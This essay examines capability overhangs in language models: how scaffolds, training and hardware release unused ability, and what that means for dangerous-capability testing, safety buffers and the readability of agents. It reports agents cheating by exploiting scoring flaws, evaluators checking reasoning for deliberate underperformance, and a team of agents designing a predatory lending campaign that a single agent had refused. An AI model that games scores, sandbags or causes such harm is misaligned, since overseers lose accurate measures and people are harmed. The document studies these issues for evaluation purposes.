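A capability overhang is ability that existing models have not yet shown but could show with little further investment. Willison (2023) quotes an early use of the phrase by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, from the month GPT-4 came out. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it over the coming years.

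### Four kinds of overhang

Ability can go unused for several reasons, and each calls for a different change.

| Kind | What releases the ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | New code around the same weights | A coding agent stops submitting empty files once the scaffold checks for them |
| Training | New weights, for a small part of the original training cost | Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of thought |
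| Hardware | A new model or method that runs on chips people already own | A company runs thousands of copies of a model on the cluster that trained it |
| Adoption | People changing how they work | An accounting firm starts using a tool it has already paid for |

A hardware overhang arises because training a model takes much more computation than running it. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. A cluster that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could in principle generate 30 trillion in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million per second. That is enough to run about 35,000 copies of the model at once, each generating 100 tokens per second. Real clusters run fewer, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

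Anyone who can prompt a model can try to exploit a scaffold overhang, but exploiting a training overhang requires access to the weights, which only the developer has unless it publishes them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* used a related term, "unhobbling", for straightforward changes that would let models show much more of their raw ability. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* calls the essay "extremely dubious" and objects that there is no limit to the stories one could tell in this way. Someone who believes a model has hidden ability can blame any failure on hobbling, so a claim about an overhang can be tested only if it specifies what change would let the model show that ability.

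### The argument for a sudden jump

For scaffolds, the argument has three premises.

1. Existing models hold ability that present scaffolds do not draw out.
2. A better scaffold costs little compared with a new model.
3. Many people can build one, since it takes only access to a model and ordinary programming.

If all three are true, ability could jump without a new model, and people who watch only training runs would get no warning.

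#### Do scaffolds leave ability unused?

Small models are a clear example. Most coding agents are designed for models that can hold a plan over many turns and use tools reliably, as frontier models can. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr tested a scaffold called little-coder with a model of under 10 billion parameters. The model did materially better with little-coder than with Aider, an established coding agent, and beat some entries on a public leaderboard. itayinbarr concludes that testers had been too quick to exclude such models.

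Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a larger gap in frontier models. In early 2026, with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding, they completed software tasks that would take people months or years, while METR's time horizons for the best models were still in the hours. But these tasks, such as writing Carlini's C compiler, were easy to check reliably, so they are weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

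Frontier models seem to have less untapped ability in everyday programming. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) removed every tool from an agent except a command line and a media viewer, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. METR also found no significant difference between simple loops and commercial coding agents. These tests compare only existing designs, so they cannot rule out a much better one that nobody has tried.

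#### Are better scaffolds cheap?

One person can write a scaffold in a few weeks, and models can now write scaffolds themselves. Running a scaffold can still be expensive if it makes hundreds of extra calls. Many scaffolds also work for only one kind of task, so someone has to build another for the next.

Some of what an agent lacks also takes time to acquire. ezyang (2026), a programming blogger, points out that the only way to gain experience of releasing a feature to users is to release one, however long that takes. ezyang expects METR's trend to break once models need more context than scaffolds can supply. A scaffold that let agents learn on the job could then make them much more capable, but only as fast as they gained experience.

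#### Would many builders produce a jump?

People find simple ideas quickly. Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation where METR began as a team, noted in 2023 that several people had independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release. The technique did not spread at first because few people had access to the model and it did not yet work very well.

If thousands of people are trying to improve scaffolds, they should find the easy gains soon after each model's release, a few at a time, which makes a sudden jump in capability less likely. A large overhang can build up only if something holds them back, such as a lack of access, money or interest.

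Models may also be too weak for a design to work. Suppose a scaffold splits a job into 20 parts that must all succeed. If the model gets each part right 90% of the time, the scaffold succeeds 12% of the time, and people abandon it. At 98% per part, it succeeds 67% of the time. Ability would jump only when a better model arrived, even if the scaffold had been public for years. AutoGPT fits this pattern, since its basic loop became useful with later models.

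### Christiano's case for early investment

Christiano argued in 2023 that companies might be missing cheap ways to improve AI. They were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a small extra investment could improve AI a great deal. Christiano compared this neglected potential to dry tinder, because once the commercial rewards grew, investment would rise sharply and progress would come quickly.

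Early work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for that later rush. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later, so powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner. But he thought a day later on was worth about twice as much for safety research, and often much more, because researchers would have more capable systems to study. Governments would also be more attentive.

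If a day of acceleration returns r days later, and each later day is worth v present days, the net benefit is

r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the gain and loss cancel out. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9.

| Days returned later (r) | A later day is worth 1 day now | 2 days now | 3 days now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
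| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Even with v fixed at 2, the result ranges from losing a full day to gaining most of one. The calculation shows what the net effect depends on, but the guesses are too uncertain to determine whether it is good or bad.

Christiano also observed that r must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by one day just brings everything forward by one day. It should be higher in neglected areas, such as agents in 2023, where investment can still grow a lot, and lower or even negative in areas that already receive heavy investment.

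That condition no longer holds for coding agents, which are now major commercial products. If r for coding has fallen to 0.1, the net benefit with v = 2 is −0.8. The argument is still plausible for work that has received much less attention.

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that scaffolds mattered much, arguing that AutoGPT did not work and that splitting a task among separate processes hardly ever beat a good prompt. The commenter expected better agents to come from reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Christiano agreed that complex agents added little at the time, but gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would eventually help about as much as chain of thought. Reinforcement learning did turn out to be central to building better agents. The evidence on splitting up tasks remains mixed, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

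### Does a model have a fixed potential?

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2023 that there is no fixed limit to what a scaffold can achieve with a given model. A scaffold can break any computer program into trivial steps and have the model carry out each one, so the whole system can do whatever the program can. Cotton-Barratt called this approach wildly impractical and meant it only as a thought experiment.

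If there is no ceiling, it is hard to say which abilities belong to the model. A scaffold that sends every chess position to a chess engine will play superhuman chess with any model that can copy out a move, but nobody would call this an overhang in the model. Some of the scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' experiment came close to this, since their code answered most of the questions without any reasoning by the target model. A more useful measure is how much ability a scaffold adds for a given amount of human work and computation.

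#### Scaffolds that improve scaffolds

Scaffolds consist largely of text and code, which language models can write. Cotton-Barratt therefore considered a loop in which a model improves its scaffold, and the improved agent then improves the scaffold further. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

Suppose the first round doubles an agent's time horizon, and each later round adds a fixed fraction q of the previous round's doublings. The total number of doublings is

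1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

If q is 0.5, the loop adds two doublings in total and the time horizon grows fourfold. If q is 0.9, it adds ten and the horizon grows about a thousandfold. If q is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something else stops it.

Cotton-Barratt thought that scaffolds alone would not cause runaway growth, but said this was a guess. It seemed more likely that better scaffolds, longer reflection, new training data and faster chip development would all help one another. Experiments with automatically designed scaffolds have not yet established a value for q. In one, the scaffolds brought no average gain on new tasks, which is a reason to doubt that q is close to 1.

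AI systems already speed up the development of their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This feedback loop includes training new models, so it does not show that improving scaffolds alone would be enough.

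### The 2025 exchange

Gabriel Alfour's *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, posted on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2025, restarted the debate. It argues in four steps.

1. Models have untapped abilities. Most of what people now know GPT-3 can do was unknown when it was released.
2. The newest models have many, because companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one.
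3. This is dangerous, because safety plans that depend on testing assume that tests reveal what models can do.
4. People underestimate the problem, because they tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist.

One commenter argued that the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out the abilities that were easiest to elicit. Models might still underperform on messy work with no clear measure of success. As a rough upper limit on this gap, the commenter suggested assuming that a better scaffold could make a model as good at messy work as it is at the checkable tasks it trained on. Running vast amounts of inference might also provide early access to the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a much higher cost.

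Nina Panickssery saw no substantial overhang and asked for a concrete task that current models could do with a general scaffold but not without one. In Panickssery's experience, models failed at difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because their thinking was shallow, and a scaffold could do little to fix that. Panickssery also argued that a scaffold written for one task contains human intelligence, so less of the result is the model's own work.

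Alfour answered by listing better prompts, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding and sampling as methods. Alfour argued that people knew much more about using models than they had three years earlier, and would know much more again in another three. Being unable to name the improvements in advance was therefore weak evidence that none existed. This is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. The list also mixes scaffold and training overhangs, since fine-tuning changes the weights.

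Another commenter suggested that a better test would be whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people drew out the older models' full abilities. Researchers could test this by putting old models in new scaffolds.

#### Coding and everything else

One commenter thought that many of the mistakes agents made in VendingBench, a simulated vending-machine business, came from poor scaffolding and too little training. The commenter estimated that people had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code as on the scaffolds for such experiments. Anthropic had also blamed missing scaffolding for many of the mistakes Claude made when it ran a small shop.

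Another reply is that models are generally worse at operating a graphical computer interface than at coding. Making more mistakes there does not prove that they have more unused ability. Settling the dispute would require putting a comparable amount of work into a scaffold for one of these neglected tasks.

#### Waiting six months

The most direct challenge to scaffold work came from a commenter who cited METR's experience. METR had worked hard to raise agents' scores on its tasks, and its scaffolds had beaten many commercial ones. METR (2024) describes an early comparison of this kind. Yet the commenter said METR had gained little compared with waiting six months for AI companies to improve their training. The commenter also doubted that the best scaffold of three years later would add more than a model released six months later.

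The same commenter noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% in a more elaborate scaffold. The seven-point gain is useful, but newer models could soon improve by as much without the elaborate scaffold. Alfour objected that METR does not specialize in building coding agents, so its limited success is weak evidence of what specialists could achieve.

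The comparison also assumes that developers will keep releasing better models. If training stalled or governments paused it, waiting would not bring better models, and people would have more reason to improve scaffolds for the ones they had.

### Converting scaffold gains into months

METR's time horizons offer a way to put a number on this comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a scaffold multiplies a model's time horizon by g, it is worth

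3.6 × log₂(g) months

of progress at this rate. The table also shows the values for a doubling time of seven months, which METR had measured for the years 2019 to 2025.

| Effect on time horizon | Worth at 3.6 months per doubling | Worth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
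| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |

The faster models improve, the sooner they overtake any given gain from a scaffold. At the current rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months, so a scaffold would have to more than triple the horizon to beat waiting that long. At the older rate, it would have had to multiply the horizon by only 1.8.

One commenter expected vast inference spending to bring a gain of 6 to 12 months. By the same measure, that would make the time horizon 3.2 to 10 times as long, a substantial overhang for anyone willing to pay for the inference.

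The conversion has several weaknesses. METR tests models inside scaffolds, so some of the improvement it attributes to time passing may come from better scaffolds. The conversion also ignores cost. A scaffold that doubles the time horizon at 50 times the price is much less useful than a new model that doubles it without raising the price. A new model also usually improves many kinds of work, while a scaffold may help with only one.

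Measurement error can be as large as the effects being measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 that is 2.3 times the central estimate, a difference equal to 4.3 months of progress at the current rate. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and the rest had estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* also reports that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Testing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes only some of this error.

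The doubling time may also be much longer for real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that length doubled only once a year, a scaffold that doubled it would equal 12 months of progress instead of 3.6.

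METR's update shows that progress is uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A scaffold that made models as good at such work as they are at coding could be worth far more than the table suggests. But no test has shown that models already have the judgement this work needs and lack only the right scaffold.

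### Did reasoning models reveal an overhang?

Reasoning models are the best historical example of an overhang, though it was mostly a training overhang. Teaching the first ones to use long chains of thought improved them greatly, and Ord estimates that it added perhaps only 1% to the cost of training.

A scaffold could not have brought out most of this ability, because base models cannot use such long chains of thought well without the training. Hardware also contributed, because companies already had chips that could run the longer chains.

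A serious objection to calling this an overhang is that reinforcement learning may have created new abilities, as it did in game-playing systems long before language models, instead of drawing out ability that was already present. The first reasoning models needed relatively little reinforcement learning, which suggests that most of their ability came from pretraining. That argument is weaker for later models. One commenter in the 2025 exchange wrote that xAI had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. With that much additional training, the gains are better described as new ability than as a release of unused ability.

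The timing also differed from the sudden jump described in the argument about scaffolds. The public saw a rapid change when o1 came out, but OpenAI had been developing the method for more than a year. Outsiders who could only write prompts could not have brought out this ability, although many people could copy the method once DeepSeek published its own version.

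## What scaffolding means for safety tests and for transparency

Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities in the scaffolds they have at the time. Customers then put it into scaffolds the developers never tried, including some invented after the tests. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the model might succeed in a different scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound, and recommend testing with the best techniques available.

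Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a red team can stand in for future users by trying to build scaffolding that helps the model do a dangerous task. The team's result is an upper limit on what users could achieve only if the team does at least as well as they will. This is hard for a small group with a deadline, because users may have years to work with the model.

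### How evaluators look for untapped ability

In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then looked for reasons the model might be much more capable than that.

- It tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and a simple loop with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own, and the time horizon in Codex was below an hour. The sets of tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough.
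- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. Beyond 5 million, the extra tokens helped only modestly.
- It removed seven tasks that were faulty or unfair, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting those runs as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes.
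- It asked OpenAI what it knew. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

METR did not verify OpenAI's statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. Outside testers depend on what the developer tells them, because a company may have better scaffolds in-house than anyone else has seen.

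METR also projected the trend in OpenAI's models six months ahead. Its worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it thought most ways of calculating the projection would give less than 20 hours. It considered such horizons too short for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on the newer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. The tasks differ, and METR had not said that 20 hours would be dangerous, but its argument no longer covers the newest models.

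Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a checklist for AISI researchers to make this kind of testing more systematic. They set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into the development of the scaffold. They also fix glaring failures, work through prompting techniques that might help, and report techniques that did not work so that colleagues do not repeat them.

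AISI considers who might misuse a model. Some people can only write prompts, while others have the expertise to judge the model's answers or the money to run a team of agents. AISI also thinks these experiments could help with forecasting, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do. This is plausible because models have often been trained to do what once required a scaffold. But AISI acknowledges that current methods are inconsistent and often do not transfer well between models or tasks.

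### Choosing a safety buffer

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures, such as restricting who can use a model, at a level of ability below the one judged dangerous. If a better scaffold appeared after release, the model should still be below the dangerous level.

Suppose a company decides that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. If a future scaffold might multiply the horizon by g, protective measures should begin at

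40 / g hours

The company could base g on the gap between existing scaffolds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes in METR's scaffold and less than 60 in Codex, a ratio of more than 2.7. The company could assume that some future scaffold will beat its best one by the same factor. It might also allow for measurement error, since the upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval was 350 minutes, about 2.2 times the central estimate.

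| What the buffer allows for | Divide by | Protective measures begin at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40 hours |
| A better scaffold | 2.7 | 14.8 hours |
| A better scaffold and measurement error | 5.8 | 6.9 hours |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the 2.7-fold buffer brings the measures forward by about five months, and the 5.8-fold buffer by about nine. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a small buffer.

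The value of g is very uncertain. METR later found no significant difference between Codex and one of its own scaffolds with GPT-5, which suggests a much smaller value. But a large capability overhang could exceed any buffer based on existing scaffolds.

A company can also build the buffer into its definition of success. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a model as having reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. At a 10% success rate, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. The low bar therefore accounts for scaffolds that sample many times, provided the user can recognise a success.

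Davidson and colleagues add that a smaller buffer may be enough if the developer monitors how people use the model and can block risky uses. This works only while the developer controls access, and it cannot take the weights back once it publishes them. They also point out that rules for large training runs would miss improvements of this kind, since building a scaffold takes very little compute.

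### What companies and governments require

Company frameworks already account for scaffolds in tests for dangerous abilities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced this practice in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. But developers still measure ordinary safety properties, such as bias and truthfulness, by sending the model single questions without a scaffold.

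The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", but Gringras notes that it does not require safety tests inside scaffolds. Neither does AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency NIST on automated benchmark tests.

### A safety test in four configurations

Gringras tested whether a model's ordinary safety scores still hold when the model is inside a scaffold. Gringras published the main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and collected 60,112 scored answers from six models. Each model answered largely the same questions in four ways.

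- With no scaffold, the model answered in a single call.
- In a ReAct loop, it could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text.
- With a critic, a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for safety and accuracy, and the model could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the results.

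The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether the model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones that sound similar.

The table shows the share of safe answers without a scaffold and the change, in percentage points, with each scaffold.

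| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

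On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, while map-reduce produced one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

These averages hide large changes on particular benchmarks. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but made models too cautious on BBQ. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and the model should say so. On the questions that can be answered, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with a critic.

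Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2% and raised the refusal benchmark score by 8.4 points. The improvement on refusals was mixed, since GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). The average sycophancy score barely changed because the models moved in opposite directions. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases without a scaffold and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

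#### Why map-reduce did badly

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras recorded what each call received and found that the answer options were almost always missing from the calls that handled separate parts of the question, and appeared only in the final call.

Gringras then put the answer options back and compared results on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. DeepSeek gave 162 safe answers without a scaffold, 101 with map-reduce, and 141 with map-reduce once the options were restored. Opus recovered about 90% of its loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the decline therefore seems to have occurred because the scaffold garbled the question, not because the model became less safe. The distinction may not matter to a user, because the final answers were still worse.

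The wording of a scaffold's instructions also mattered. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. Mistral scored 88.7% on BBQ without these review steps, 89.3% with mild instructions and 66.7% with aggressive ones. The score fell mainly because Mistral stopped answering questions that had a clear answer. But aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised Llama 4's score on TruthfulQA from 69.0% to 87.7%.

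#### How much the scaffold matters

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The scaffold's share is low partly because gains for some models cancelled out losses for others, so it does not mean that developers can ignore the scaffold. Gringras also cites a study of 750 tasks for agents acting in physical environments, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

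The way researchers ask and score a question can matter as much as the scaffold. When Gringras removed the answer options and had another model grade free-form replies, the sycophancy score rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on the same questions. The least sycophantic of the five models was GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version and Opus on the free-form version. The two versions were graded differently, so the models' behaviour does not explain the whole gap. In a separate check, grading refusals by keyword instead of with a model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

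The scaffolds were simple and built for the experiment, and the tasks were single questions, not long jobs with real tools. Gringras also used Opus, one of the models under test, to build most of the testing software. Excluding Opus, the average loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3. The study did not test dangerous abilities or whether agents take harmful actions. It gives good evidence that a safety score for a bare model may not hold inside a scaffold, and that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test.

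### Are readable scaffolds safer?

Scaffolds may also make AI easier to understand. Christiano thought that agents built from readable steps were safer than equally capable systems trained end to end (on whole tasks, with rewards for the final result). Cotton-Barratt took a similar view.

Christiano reasoned that an agent like AutoGPT pursues a goal through steps that a person would judge sensible, so it should reject a plan that people would find unacceptable. He added that nobody has to express the goal as a measurable score, which a system could learn to cheat, and that people can read the messages between the agent's parts and intervene. If a scaffold supplies more of the ability, the model inside it can also be weaker, which he thought would make it less likely to deceive its developers.

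In a comment, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he expected better agents to come from reinforcement learning on whole tasks. He argued that models trained this way would plan more internally and that their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to that planning. He thought they would be especially hard to audit and align.

Christiano answered that training on whole tasks would probably add little, and that models trained this way would still use understandable steps and tools made for people. He offered to bet that the gaps between immediate answers, chain of thought and tool use would keep widening.

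#### What happened

Habryka was right that much of the skill would come from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

Agents also cheated, which Christiano had hoped to avoid. He had thought they might become about as useful as people before cheating became serious. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in some runs, and counting those runs as successes would have made its measured time horizon 42% longer.

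As Christiano predicted, agents still write their reasoning in words, run ordinary commands and keep notes in files. Even the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem organised themselves through a database of tasks that a person could read. Gringras needed such records to find where map-reduce lost the answer options, and nobody can yet trace a fault as easily through a single forward pass.

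A readable record shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Models sometimes reach correct answers through invalid written steps, and the newest ones can solve much harder problems without writing anything down. Evaluators still find the written reasoning useful. METR searched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none, though it called its evidence on this question weak.

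Readable steps do not guarantee good behaviour. In Gringras's study, map-reduce divided the work most explicitly and had the worst average score. In the simulated bank, a team of agents whose messages were all in plain language designed a predatory lending campaign that a single agent had refused to work on.

Christiano's claim was about systems of equal ability, which none of this evidence compares directly. A fair test would compare a weak model in an elaborate scaffold with a strong model in a simple one, where both score equally on the same tasks. This is hard to arrange now because developers train even small models with reinforcement learning and on the recorded output of scaffolds.
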